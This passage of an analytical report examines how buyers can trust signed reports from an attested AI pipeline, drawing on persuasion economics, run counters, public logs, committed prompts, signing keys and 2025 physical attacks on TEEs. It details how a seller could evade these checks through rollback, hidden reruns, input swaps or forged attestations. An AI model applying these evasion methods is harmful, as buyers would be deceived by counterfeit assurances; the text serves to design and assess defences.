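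Arieli and Stewart's main result uses weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires the receiver to apply Bayes's rule only to messages that the sender's expected strategy could produce. After any other message, the receiver may believe anything. A buyer could even decide that the pump is bad after seeing unexpected, conclusive proof that it is good. This threat keeps the seller to the expected test, but it seems implausible if the buyer trusts the chip that signed the proof.

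### Non-credible beliefs

Dai and colleagues use a stronger concept, which requires the receiver to accept conclusive evidence even when it is unexpected, and their results are more pessimistic. In their model, the first experiment is public, and the sender may hide the results of any later ones.

Their main example has three actions. Applied to the pumps, suppose a buyer can order zero, two or three, and the seller wants to sell as many as possible. A quarter of pump models are good. The buyer orders none if the estimated probability that the model is good is below 1/3, three if it is above 2/3, and two in between. A fully committed seller would use a test that reports "promising" for every good model and two-thirds of bad ones. A "promising" report raises the estimate to 1/3, just enough for an order of two. The test reports "promising" three-quarters of the time, so the seller sells 1.5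 pumps on average, compared with 0.75 if it always revealed the quality.

After a "promising" report, however, the seller would like to run a second, perfectly accurate test in secret. If the model turns out to be good, the seller shows the proof and sells three pumps. If it turns out to be bad, the seller says nothing and hopes to sell two. A buyer who expects this becomes suspicious of a "promising" report on its own. If half of sellers can run the second test, the estimate after such a report is

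(1/4 × 1/2) ÷ (1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/5

and the buyer orders nothing. Dai and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives this seller its commitment payoff.

They call the estimate of 1/3 a non-credible belief. A belief is non-credible if the sender would do better by proving one of the states that the receiver still considers possible. Here, every estimate strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible. At 0, the buyer has ruled out the good state, and from 2/3 upwards the buyer already orders the maximum.

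The central theorem covers settings where states and actions have a natural order, as here. If the sender's best experiment leads only to credible beliefs, the sender can reach its commitment payoff however uncertain the receiver is about the number of runs. If it leads to a non-credible belief, some kinds of uncertainty keep the sender a fixed amount below that payoff in every equilibrium. The proof compares senders who have different numbers of runs. A sender with one extra run can copy a sender without it and use the extra run to look for conclusive good news. If senders got close to the commitment payoff, these gains would add up over many possible numbers of runs until the senders with the most runs earned more than the largest possible payoff, which is impossible.

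The two papers give the same answer for the original pump example. The best rule there gives estimates of 0 and 3/4, and both are credible because at 0 the buyer knows the pump is bad, and at 3/4 the buyer already buys it. The papers give different answers for the three-action example because the buyer can ignore the seller's conclusive proof only under the weak concept. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Arieli and Stewart also require the receiver to believe evidence that rules out a state. Their result then needs a further condition, which matches Dai and colleagues' requirement of credible beliefs when the sender's preferences don't depend on the state.

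Even with credible beliefs, the seller is not guaranteed 2/3. Dai and colleagues show that if the number of possible runs has no upper limit, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals the state. The pump seller would then get 1/2, and the buyer would get the full benefit of knowing the quality.

### Cheap runs of a fixed pipeline

In both models, the sender can design a test with any level of accuracy. A certified AI pipeline has whatever error rate the auditor measured, and the seller cannot lower it to make up for extra runs.

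In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) study a test of fixed accuracy. Each run costs the sender something, and after each result the sender decides whether to run the test again. A favourable result is informative only if senders in the bad state sometimes give up before they get one.

Suppose the test is right seven times in eight and the two states are equally likely. The value of one favourable report then depends on how much a sale is worth compared with the cost of a run:

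| Value of a sale, in multiples of the cost of a run | What the seller does | Buyer's estimate after one favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 to 4.5 | Gives up after one failure | 87.5% |
| 4.6 to 7.1 | Gives up after two failures | 81% |
| 8 or more | Continues until it succeeds | 50% |

An AI pipeline is far into the last row. If a run costs one cent and the profit on a pump is $100, the ratio is 10,000. The buyer could discourage sellers whose early runs had failed by asking for several favourable reports, but in this model the buyer would have to ask for more than 1,250 before they meant anything. If runs are free, no number of favourable reports can persuade the buyer.

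Charging for each run would help only if the fee were high. A run would have to cost about $22 to make the seller give up after one failure. Expensive zero-knowledge proofs do not discourage repeated runs in this way, because the seller has to prove only the run it shows. Felgenhauer and Schulte also find that the same evidence is worth less when the sender has more at stake. A buyer should therefore trust a receipt from the same pipeline less when the seller's profit on the pump is larger.

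The seller could get a much stricter pipeline certified, as Arieli and Stewart's construction requires. If sellers could run it 1,000 times on average, it would have to report no more than about one bad pump in 2,000 as good. To show this with 95 percent confidence, an auditor would have to test about 6,000 bad pumps without seeing a false "good" report, which is infeasible for industrial pumps.

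Hidden runs can benefit a buyer who expects them, if the seller can improve the test. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, compare private and public experimentation when the sender designs each experiment. In the best equilibria with private experimentation, the sender persuades less often than with public experimentation, and the receiver gets better information.

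### Attesting the number of runs

Dai and colleagues find that if the receiver knows how many hidden runs the sender could have made, the sender still gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. Suppose the sender is a seller who can run exactly five additional tests, and the buyer knows this. The seller can run five uninformative tests and show all five results, which proves that it has hidden none.

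Their paper does not discuss attestation, but the result suggests that an attestation scheme should either prove how many times the pipeline ran or publish every run. This inference depends on the count covering every run that could have given the seller a report to show.

In the original pump example, proving that the report came from the first run would be enough, because a seller whose first report was "bad" could not produce a "good" receipt numbered 1. But a low number does not rule out later runs, which matter in cases like the three-action example. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a sender who, when showing a result, must also show all earlier ones but may hide later ones.

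In Lou's example, a professor wants a pay rise and the dean initially puts the chance that the professor's research is good at 1/5. The dean gives a small rise at an estimate of 2/5 and a big one at 4/5, which are worth 1 and 1.2 to the professor. With public experiments, the professor gets the small rise half the time, for an average of 0.5. With private ones, the dean suspects that a professor with moderately good evidence has looked for more and hidden a failure. The professor's best choice is then a strict test that leads to the big rise one time in four, for an average of 0.3. (Lou's draft gives the chance as 40 percent, but the test's error rates imply 25.)

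One way to number the runs is with a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down. The approved program adds one to the counter before each run and includes the new number in the signature. If the program added one only after releasing the answer, the seller could cut the power whenever it disliked the result, and that run would not be counted.

The counter's reliability depends on where it is stored. AIR's count resets at every restart, so a seller could restart the program after each bad report. Saving the count on an encrypted disk does not solve this. The seller cannot edit the encrypted file, but it can copy the disk before a run and restore the copy afterwards. This restoration, called a rollback, leaves the program with the old count. To prevent it, the counter has to be in hardware that the seller cannot reset, or on outside computers that the program must contact before every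 run.

Even a perfect counter doesn't stop a seller who has a second machine. Both machines have the same measurement, so the seller can run the pipeline on each and show whichever first receipt is better. To prevent this, the buyer's software would have to accept only one named machine, or all the machines would have to share a counter.

Deciding what to count is also hard. If the program counts every run on a busy website, a reader can't tell from receipt number 48,213 how many earlier runs concerned this pump. If it instead keeps a separate count for each exact question, the seller can restart the count at 1 by adding a comma. The safest choice is to count by product and have the program write the question from a fixed template.

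An append-only run log publishes each run. Before a run, the program sends an outside log an entry identifying the product. It releases the answer only after the log confirms the entry, then adds the result to the log. Rollback no longer helps the seller, because the log is on someone else's computers and every machine must use the same log. The buyer can look up all entries for the pump and treat a missing result as a bad one, although an honest seller's server may have crashed. The operator could show different versions of the log to different people, so outsiders need to keep copies of the log's combined hash and compare them.

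Neither a counter nor a log covers runs outside the attested system. An operator that has the weights can try different wordings on an ordinary server until one produces "good", and then make a single attested run with that wording. If it can also choose the random seed, it can be sure of the result.

Fixing the seed limits this. The seed could come from the buyer's nonce, or from a public source of random numbers after the seller has fixed the input. The seller then cannot know the official result in advance, and repeating the run with the same input and seed should give the same report. There are three gaps:

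- Rounding differences can still change the text, except in the whole-number models used for zero-knowledge proofs.
- A small change to the input can produce a different report from the same seed, so a seller that is free to reword the question can keep trying.
- A seller can pose as a buyer and send many nonces. A report on a public product page that used someone else's nonce therefore proves little.

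Registration closes the second gap. The seller publishes the pipeline, the exact input and the number of runs before starting, and buyers ignore any report that does not match. The registry has to be public and searchable by product, so that buyers can tell if a seller has registered fifty slightly different plans and shown them only the one that gave a favorable report. A registered input, a seed taken later from a public source and a shared log would leave the seller with little more than one draw per pump. The seller could still test wordings beforehand and register the one that gets praise most often, which is the problem of prompt choice again.

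### What happened with clinical trials

Drug companies face the same temptation to run several trials and publish the best. According to legal filings that Dai and colleagues cite, GSK concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

A 2007 US law and a later rule require companies to register certain trials and post their results. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, they must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date.

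The law seems to have worked well for trials that regulators were examining anyway. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of approved neuropsychiatric drugs before and after the law applied:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trials registered | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Results posted in the registry | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
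| Trials without a positive result that stayed unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Trials without a positive result published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

Compliance was much worse across all trials. Dai and colleagues cite a study which found that only 40.9 percent of the 4,209 trials required to report results in 2018 and 2019 did so within the one-year limit.

The law also does not cover most of the more than 500,000 studies in the US registry, including phase 1 drug trials, the earliest tests in people, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. In *Seamless trials in oncology*, 17.1 percent of phase 1 cancer trials had posted results, compared with 55.0 percent of trials that combined phases 1 and 2. The legal duty may explain part of this difference, but the two groups could also differ in other ways.

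An AI run is much easier to conceal than a clinical trial, because the patients, doctors and hospitals involved in a trial know that it took place. A voluntary registry of AI runs would therefore probably do worse than the medical one. But an attested program can withhold an answer until the log has confirmed the entry, so compliance for attested runs would not depend on the seller's goodwill.

*Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer 2021) uses a model of a researcher and a journal editor to show that registration can also encourage faking and leave the editor worse off. In one example, a claim is equally likely to be true or false. The researcher gains 1 from publishing it if it is true and 0.7 if it is false. Each test is right 80 percent of the time and reduces the researcher's payoff by 0.15, while faking a result reduces it by 0.75. Without registration,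 the researcher runs up to four tests and gives up if all of them fail. With registration, the researcher can run only one test and fakes a positive result if it fails. The editor gains 1 from each true claim published and loses 1 from each false one, so registration lowers the editor's average payoff from 0.204 to 0. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz) likewise argues that preregistration does not change scientists' incentives.

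Attestation makes this kind of faking much harder, so registration and attestation work better together than alone. But a seller limited to one honest run has more to gain from attacking the chip that signs the result.

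## Fixing the reporting rule before the facts are known

A receipt proves where one report came from. To earn the 2/3 that a committed seller gets in the pump example, the seller must also convince buyers that it could not have arranged a different report once it knew about the pump. This takes six conditions:

1. The seller fixes the rule before it learns the state. Otherwise it can choose a rule to suit the pump, such as a prompt that checks only the seals when the motor is faulty.
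2. The buyer knows the rule, or at least how often it praises good and bad pumps. Bayes's rule needs both rates.
3. The rule covers the inputs. A seller that picks three reviews out of ten can get praise for any pump from an unbiased model.
4. Every run is visible. Otherwise the seller can repeat the run until it likes the answer.
5. Only the attested program can issue reports. Grigor and colleagues cite cases of developers who impersonated their own AI agents for financial gain.
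6. Nobody can change the rule unnoticed. Last month's error rates mislead a buyer if the seller replaced the prompt yesterday.

The first condition is hard to meet literally, because a company usually knows something about its pumps before it sets up an assistant. Meeting it matters less if buyers accept only one rule for the whole catalogue, because a seller with a bad pump then cannot switch to another.

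The rule should also say when the pipeline runs. Grigor and colleagues say their system authenticates an agent's outputs but does not make the agent independent of its operator. An operator can still delay or suppress outputs. A pump seller, for example, could wait for a run of good reviews before asking for a report.

### Committing to a rule without publishing it

Publishing the rule lets everyone inspect it and notice changes, but it also reveals trade secrets. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) shows how to commit to a secret mechanism without a trusted go-between. A mechanism is a rule, such as that of an auction, that turns participants' reports into an outcome.

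The poet Goethe wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for one of his works. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and asked the publisher for a bid. If the bid reached the minimum, the publisher would get the work at that minimum price, and otherwise there would be no deal. The publisher's best strategy was to bid the most he was willing to pay, since a higher bid could not raise the price. The lawyer held the minimum so that Goethe could not raise it after seeing the bid. But the lawyer leaked it, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

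Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with three messages:

1. The designer sends a cryptographic commitment to the mechanism, with a zero-knowledge proof that it has certain properties. One might be that participants do best by telling the truth.
2. The participant sends a bid or other report.
3. The designer announces the outcome and proves that the committed mechanism gives that outcome for that report.

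The protocol has to satisfy two competing requirements. One is "hiding", which means that the messages reveal nothing about the mechanism beyond its proven properties and the outcome. More precisely, suppose someone sees one run each of two mechanisms with the same proven properties, in random order. Without enormous computing power, they cannot tell which run came from which mechanism with a probability noticeably above 1/2. This remains true after the third message if the reports and outcomes were the same in both runs.

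"Committing" means that if the participant's checks pass, the outcome came from a mechanism that depended only on what the designer knew before sending the first message. The probability of an exception is at most ε, a tiny number set in advance. This definition formalizes the first of the six conditions.

A hidden price shows how both can hold. The seller writes the price in binary and picks a secret exponent ρ for each digit. It computes g^ρ for a 0 or h^ρ for a 1, where g and h are public numbers picked at random, and publishes the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With g = 2, h = 3 and the prime 23, the seller might publish 12, which is the remainder of both 2¹⁰ and 3⁴, so the buyer cannot tell whether the digit is 0 or 1. With numbers this small, the seller could find both exponents and later claim either digit, but nobody knows a feasible way to do so with a prime hundreds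 of digits long.

Suppose Goethe's price is 6 (110 in binary) and the publisher bids 4. Goethe has to prove that the price is at least 5 (101) without revealing it. This is true if, for every 1 in 101, the price has a 1 either in the same place or in an earlier place where 101 has a 0. The first digits are both 1. For the last digit, the 1 in the middle of 110 meets the condition. Goethe proves that he knows the exponent of h for at least one of the middle and last digits, without showing which. If the bid had reached the price, he would have revealed the price and the exponents.

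A quantum computer could break this version, but Canetti and colleagues' general construction can also be based on problems that experts expect to be hard even for quantum computers.

Their method also handles rules that involve chance. The seller commits to a random number, the buyer then sends another, and the two numbers together determine the draw. Neither side can control the draw as long as the other chooses at random. The seller's number stays secret, so the buyer sees the outcome but not the draw.

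Keeping the random draw secret matters for persuasion. Suppose the rule calls a bad pump "good" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 1/3. If the buyer sees a number below 1/3, the report would have been "good" either way, so the buyer ignores the report and doesn't buy. If the number is higher, the report reveals the pump's quality. The pump then sells with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, half the commitment payoff. A language model's seed is less revealing, because a buyer without the weights cannot work out what the model would have written about a different pump.

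### The same method for a secret prompt

Canetti and colleagues write about auctions, contracts and similar rules, but by analogy a pump seller could commit to a secret system prompt. The seller would first publish commitments to the model and the prompt, and prove some property of the prompt. The buyer would then send a question and a random number, and the seller would return the report with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model wrote it using the committed prompt.

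In an auction, the bidder supplies the input and knows what it was. Here the report also depends on documents about the pump, so the proof has to cover those documents too, and someone has to vouch for them.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what to prove about the prompt, because there is no exact definition of a fair prompt like the one economists agree on for a truthful auction.

| Property of the prompt | Exact enough to prove? | Weakness |
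|---|---|---|
| It matches an approved template except for the shop's name | Yes | The "name" could contain an instruction |
| It contains no brand name from a public list | Yes | It could say "recommend the pump with the blue casing" |
| It is the same for every product | Yes | It could favour whichever product has the highest profit margin |
| With it, the model praises at most 10 of 200 listed bad pumps | Yes, by proving 200 runs | It could tell the model to be honest about those 200 |
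| It is neutral | No | People disagree about what counts as neutral |

The fourth property is the most useful because it concerns what the pipeline does rather than how the prompt is worded. To remove its weakness, an outsider should choose the test pumps after the seller has committed to the prompt. A laboratory must also establish that the pumps are bad, since no proof about a computation can show that.

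Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that their method can prove a mechanism follows the letter of a law only if someone can state the law precisely, and that checking whether it follows the spirit may require a person to look at the mechanism. For a secret prompt, that person would be the auditor.

A TEE could do the same job faster. A public program like the one Jin and colleagues put around a private agent could compare the prompt with the published commitment before each run and block the run if they differed.

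### A signing key that no person holds

A TEE can also meet the fifth condition, that only the program can issue reports. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) uses a technique called key encumbrance, in which a program generates a private key and uses it only as a fixed policy allows. No user or administrator ever knows the key. In *Crossroads* (2026), the policy likewise determines who can obtain a signature on which message.

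As with Phala's receipts, the chip attests to the public key and the program does the signing. For the pump assistant, the policy would let the program sign a text only if the approved pipeline wrote it from the registered inputs. Someone still has to examine the program, because a malicious one could leak its own key, as *Blindfold* (2022) points out.

The program has to create the key itself, because a seller who supplied it could have kept a copy. *I-HITL* (2026) adds that even a key created inside a device may be extractable if the device's policy permits it, so the verifier has to check the policy as well as the key's origin.

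Austgen and colleagues describe a policy as a function

Γ(P, m, st) → 0 or 1

where P is the person asking for a signature, m is the message and st is the current state of the system. The program signs only if the result is 1. A second function, β, takes the current policy and a proposed new one, and decides whether the person asking may make the change. For a buyer, β is as important as Γ. If it lets the seller change the policy alone and at once, the seller can authorise any text it likes, and the key provides no commitment. If β always returns 0, nobody can ever change the policy. In between, it could require an auditor's approval or a month's public notice.

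Storing the key creates another loophole. When a program in Intel's older SGX system closes, it loses its keys unless it has saved them in encrypted form. *Blindfold* explains that different programs signed by the same developer can derive the same encryption key. A seller that developed the approved program could therefore write a second one that decrypts the saved signing key and prints it. Tying the encryption to the program's exact measurement prevents this, but then an updated program cannot read the old key.

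Key encumbrance can also undermine commitments. Austgen and colleagues built a system that lets people secretly rent out blockchain privileges, including votes, that are supposed to be non-transferable. If β required an auditor's signature, the auditor could rent the seller limited use of the approval key in the same way, and the public record would look normal.

### Programs that promise to forget

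*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies TEEs as a different kind of commitment device, one that makes a promise to forget believable. In one example, a shop with no costs offers a product to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days. The shop does not know this amount, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

A shop that remembers the first day charges 0.3. If the customer buys, it charges 0.6 on the second day, and otherwise it charges 0.3 again. The customer expects this and buys on the first day only if the product is worth at least 0.6 to them. The shop's average revenue is

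0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

where 0.4 is the chance that the customer buys on both days and 0.3 the chance that they buy only on the second. A shop that forgets charges 0.5 each day. The customer has no reason to hold back, and buys on both days half the time, so the average revenue is 0.5.

Forgetting helps the shop, as commitment does, because the shop does better if its customer knows it cannot use what it learns. The customer must be able to see that the shop has forgotten. Attestation could show this if the purchase record existed only inside the TEE, but not if the shop also kept card receipts or camera footage.

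A pump manufacturer may have detailed failure records but fear that they would reach competitors. Schlegel and Sun suggest that an AI agent in a TEE could evaluate confidential information and then delete it. The assistant could read all the records, write the pump report and keep nothing. Deletion would make the manufacturer more willing to share its records, but the buyer would still need evidence that they were complete.

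### Why counting reports is not enough

A simpler alternative might be an audit log that shows only how often each report appeared. If a seller announces that it will call 60 percent of its products "good", outsiders can easily see if it calls 90 percent good instead. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study what a sender can still do undetected when receivers can check only these frequencies.

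In the paper's main example, 30 percent of a dealer's used cars are good and 70 percent are bad. A buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 1 on a bad one, so buys only if the car is at least as likely to be good as bad. The dealer earns 2 from any sale, and gets 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one. Under full commitment, the dealer's best rule is to pass every good car and three in seven bad ones, or 60 percent of all cars.

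The dealer can secretly fail all the good cars and pass six in seven bad ones instead. It still passes 60 percent:

| | Announced rule | Secret swap |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that pass | 60% | 60% |
| Share of passed cars that are good | 50% | 0% |
| Dealer's average payoff | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Average payoff of a buyer who trusts the label | 0 | −0.6 |

Buyers who recognize this will not buy. Lin and Liu prove that no rule avoids the problem, because whenever some cars sell and others do not, the dealer gains by swapping good cars that sell with bad ones that do not.

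The result depends on what the sender wants. The pump seller in the running example earns the same from every sale and nothing from an unsold pump, so it gains nothing by swapping labels. Lin and Liu show that for such a sender, publishing the frequencies can replace full commitment. But this seller gains nothing from accurate labels either. If testing pumps costs money, the seller could label two in three "good" at random, and the log would look the same.

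A seller that pays for warranty repairs has a better reason to be accurate, since it earns more from selling a good pump than a bad one. Lin and Liu give a similar example of a school that prefers to place its stronger students in jobs. Swapping grades between strong and weak students would hurt the school, so employers need only check how often it gives each grade.

A useful audit log therefore has to link each report to a particular product. An auditor could then inspect a random sample. If the dealer had followed its announced rule, the chance of finding no good cars among ten that passed would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent, so ten inspections would almost certainly expose the swap.

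With an attested pipeline, the dealer cannot swap the labels directly, because the program assigns them. The dealer could still swap the inputs by attaching a good car's inspection photographs to a bad car's serial number. The hash in the log would match those photographs, so only someone who looked at the car would notice the swap.

### The costs of binding

If the seller cannot change the reporting rule, it cannot fix mistakes in it. For example, the assistant might misread pressures given in bar as pounds per square inch, and so reject every high-pressure pump. But a seller that can fix this immediately can also change the prompt to make the assistant's reports less honest. A notice period gives buyers and auditors time to object to a change, but the wrong reports continue until the period ends, and the new version needs a new certificate.

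The policy could let a seller withdraw praise immediately but make it wait to add any, because a seller that always wants the sale has no reason to withdraw a deserved "good" report. This would not be safe if the seller had several pumps, because it could withdraw praise from one to steer buyers towards a more profitable one.

Some relevant facts emerge only after the rule is fixed, and the rule may not provide for them. If the manufacturer recalls a pump after the seller has registered the reviews the model will read, a model following a strict rule will keep praising the pump. Schlegel and Sun mention a similar weakness in contracts, incomplete specification. A language model has an advantage over a contract in one respect, because an instruction to "take account of any serious new information" will produce some answer in any situation. But the auditor's error rates do not cover situations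 that were missing from the test, and the seller could abuse the instruction by supplying only the new information that helps its case.

The seller can also still talk to the buyer through other channels. After the assistant reports that a pump is bad, a salesperson can phone the buyer and say the report is out of date. In theory this does no harm, because a rational buyer ignores unverified claims from someone who always wants the sale.

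Evidence from outside the attested system can matter even to a rational buyer. In the three-action example based on Dai and colleagues' paper, the possibility of a secret, accurate second test made a "promising" report worthless. That test could take place in an ordinary laboratory, where the system's run counters and logs would not record it. A large purchaser could require sellers by contract to disclose every test, but it would depend on the courts to enforce that promise.

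## How reliable the hardware signature is when the sender owns the machine

A run counter, a committed prompt and a signing key that no person holds are effective only if the chip's owner cannot override the chip. In the pump case, the seller may own the chip. If it runs the assistant on its own servers, it can open the machines, attach equipment to them and take as long as it needs without anyone outside the company noticing.

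Chip makers generally do not promise to stop an attacker who has physical access to the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against" ("secure enclave" is another name for a TEE). He explains that TEEs are attractive because one company runs the chip and another secures it.

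Some people in the industry have a more modest aim. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain network on TEEs, quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential machines. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the parties a customer trusts, and sees the technology as a way to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over its customers' data. The exclusion is reasonable for that purpose, but the pump buyer is worried about the company that runs the machine.

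### The attacks of autumn 2025

In September and October 2025, academic researchers disclosed three physical attacks on TEEs, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The first two worked only on servers with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* describes TEE.fail, which researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech developed for current machines. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys, including attestation keys, from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

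Anyone with an attestation key can sign any measurement. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail team forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A pump seller could forge a report with the approved measurement and the buyer's nonce, and the buyer's software would accept it.

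The seller may not need to forge the chip's report. If it read the program's receipt-signing key from the TEE's memory, it could sign praise it had typed by hand, and the chip's genuine report would still support the signature.

The attack also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could run AI workloads without TEE protection while making them appear protected.

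Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks are still out of scope, as it had stated before the research. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. The Ritual author says Intel cannot repair its memory encryption with a firmware update, so affected servers will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use.

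By mid-2026 the chips were no better protected, but operators had become stricter about whose machines they accepted. The WireTap researchers had used a forged attestation to join the test network of the blockchain platform Secret Network and obtain a secret that its machines share. The researchers recommended that such networks stop admitting machines based on attestation alone. Every network that published a response to the attacks either already had further admission rules or added them.

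### How much reliability persuasion needs

A forgeable signature may still be useful. How useful it is depends on the cut-off of 2/3 in Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin's model of weak institutions. Let c, the credibility, be the probability that the signed report came from the certified pipeline.

A seller that can forge always writes "good". Suppose the certified pipeline praises every good pump and a fraction b of bad ones. Good pumps then always get a "good" report, and bad pumps get one with probability

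f = c × b + (1 − c)

Good and bad pumps are equally common, so the buyer's estimate after a "good" report is 1 ÷ (1 + f). This reaches 3/4 only if f is at most 1/3. Setting f to 1/3 and solving for b gives

b = 1 − 2/(3c)

which is 1/3 when c is 1, and 0 when c is 2/3. Anywhere in that range, the seller can have a pipeline with exactly this error rate certified. Adoption is then 2/3, the full commitment payoff.

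If c is below 2/3, forgery alone makes f greater than 1/3. Bad pumps then get too many "good" reports even when the pipeline never makes a mistake, and adoption falls to 0. Adding more kinds of message would not help, since a forger would use whichever one led to a sale.

The seller keeps its 2/3 only if it adjusts the pipeline. If the pipeline already reports one bad pump in three as good, any known risk of forgery prevents a sale. At c = 0.95, for example, the buyer's estimate after a "good" report is 73 percent, just too low for a sale. A seller whose chips are under suspicion would therefore need a stricter pipeline and a new certificate.

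The table also shows what happens if buyers insist on an accurate pipeline, with b = 0.

| Chance that the signature is sound | Highest error rate the pipeline can have | Adoption with an accurate pipeline | Buyer's payoff with an accurate pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 26% | 55% | 0.35 |
| 80% | 17% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 67% | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| 60% | None low enough | 0 | 0 |

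With an accurate pipeline, a weaker signature helps the seller until c falls to 2/3, because the seller can occasionally forge a report to sell a bad pump while buyers still find it worthwhile to believe the reports. Buyers bear the whole cost of these forgeries. The seller therefore has little reason to pay for better hardware until its customers' trust is close to the threshold, where a small loss of trust would end all its sales.

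The threshold depends on the stakes. If p is the prior and q the estimate the buyer needs, the signature must be sound with a probability of at least

1 − p(1 − q) ÷ (q(1 − p))

A buyer who would lose 9 on a bad pump instead of 3 needs an estimate of 90 percent, and the threshold rises from 2/3 to 8/9, so a signature good enough for a garden pump may be useless for one that cools a reactor.

### When forgery is likelier for bad pumps

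The analysis so far has assumed that forgery is equally likely for good and bad pumps. In practice, a seller with a good pump has no need to forge, since the certified pipeline would produce a favorable report anyway.

Only the soundness of signatures on bad pumps matters to the calculation, because good pumps get a "good" report either way. Suppose one seller in five can forge, so that c is 0.8 on average. If these sellers have the same mix of pumps as everyone else, the seller in the example still gets its 2/3. But if only sellers with bad pumps break their chips, they account for two in five of the bad pumps. The signature on a bad pump is then sound only 60 percent of the time, the buyer's estimate cannot rise above 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71 percent, and nobody buys. When all the forgery concerns bad pumps, c therefore has to average at least 5/6.

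A seller that has extracted a key can also use it to forge reports for its whole catalogue until someone revokes the key. At a profit of $100 a pump, ten extra sales would pay for $1,000 of equipment, although the seller would also need the skill to use it and would risk being caught. When the seller owns the machine, c therefore depends mostly on how many sellers have that skill and how much they fear the consequences, and nobody has measured either.

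### Machines in someone else's data centre

The most direct remedy is to keep the machine away from the seller. Large cloud companies protect their servers with armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, so a pump seller that rents one has no physical access to it. An insider could still carry out the attack, but it would be difficult to bring in the equipment, install it on a running machine and get the data out without colleagues noticing.

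Renting does not help if the seller can secretly move the software back to its own building, so the buyer needs proof of where the machine is. An ordinary attestation does not include this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares what the main hosts offered in 2026:

| Host | Signed proof that the machine is there? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nitro) | Yes, in the same signature as the measurement | No encrypted memory, so no protection from an insider with physical access |
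| Microsoft Azure | Yes | The chip measures a layer of Microsoft's software that outsiders cannot match to its published source code |
| Google Cloud (confidential virtual machines) | No | Anyone can run Google's published firmware elsewhere and get the same attestation |
| OVH and OpenMetal | No | The attestation looks the same as one from an attacker's garage |

Intel has published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that would fill the gap. The company running a server signs a statement containing an identifier that appears in every attestation from that server's chip, and the buyer's software checks that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the attestation. Any host could sign such statements, including smaller ones like OVH. But Intel had not released the tools, and AMD's chips had no equivalent.

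A host's statement is only as reliable as the host. If the buyer's software accepted any signer, the seller could set up a hosting company and vouch for itself. The software therefore needs a list of approved hosts, and someone has to decide who belongs on it. The remedy also doesn't help when the sender owns the cloud. If Microsoft attests to one of its own AI reports from an Azure machine, the proof of the machine's location is Microsoft's own statement.

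Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several blockchain companies, replaces the host's signature with outside witnesses, who check in person that a particular provider holds a particular machine. One of the companies is Phala, whose service signs individual AI outputs. The TEE.fail team had demonstrated its attack on Phala's software. The witnesses must check every processor separately, and the public register of results was not yet searchable. A visit also shows only where the machine was that day. The project plans continuous monitoring but has not introduced it.

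A reader of the Ritual author's review asked whether it meant that TEEs don't work and people should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that the attacks require physical access, which these companies prevent, but conceded that governments could still compel a host to cooperate. Cloud hosting is a real improvement for the pump buyer, because a cloud company has far less interest than the seller in whether a pump sells.

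### Revoking keys

A chip maker can revoke an attestation key it knows is stolen, but a seller that extracts the key from its own machine has no reason to report the theft. Outsiders would have to infer the theft from the forged reports, for example when one fails a later zero-knowledge proof. Revoking every key from the affected chips would also shut out honest sellers, and a dishonest seller could extract the replacement key the same way.

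Revocation works better when combined with custody. Under Intel's standard, resetting a server gives it a new identifier and invalidates the host's earlier statements about it. A host could therefore reset each machine on arrival and only then sign a statement for it. If the seller had extracted a key while it still had the machine, reports forged with that key would not match a current statement from the host.

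A leaked key also casts doubt on old receipts, because anyone who has the key can backdate a forgery. Nobody can then tell a genuine receipt issued last year from a forgery made today. An outside log solves this if it recorded the genuine receipt before the leak.

### Several machines, or no trusted chip

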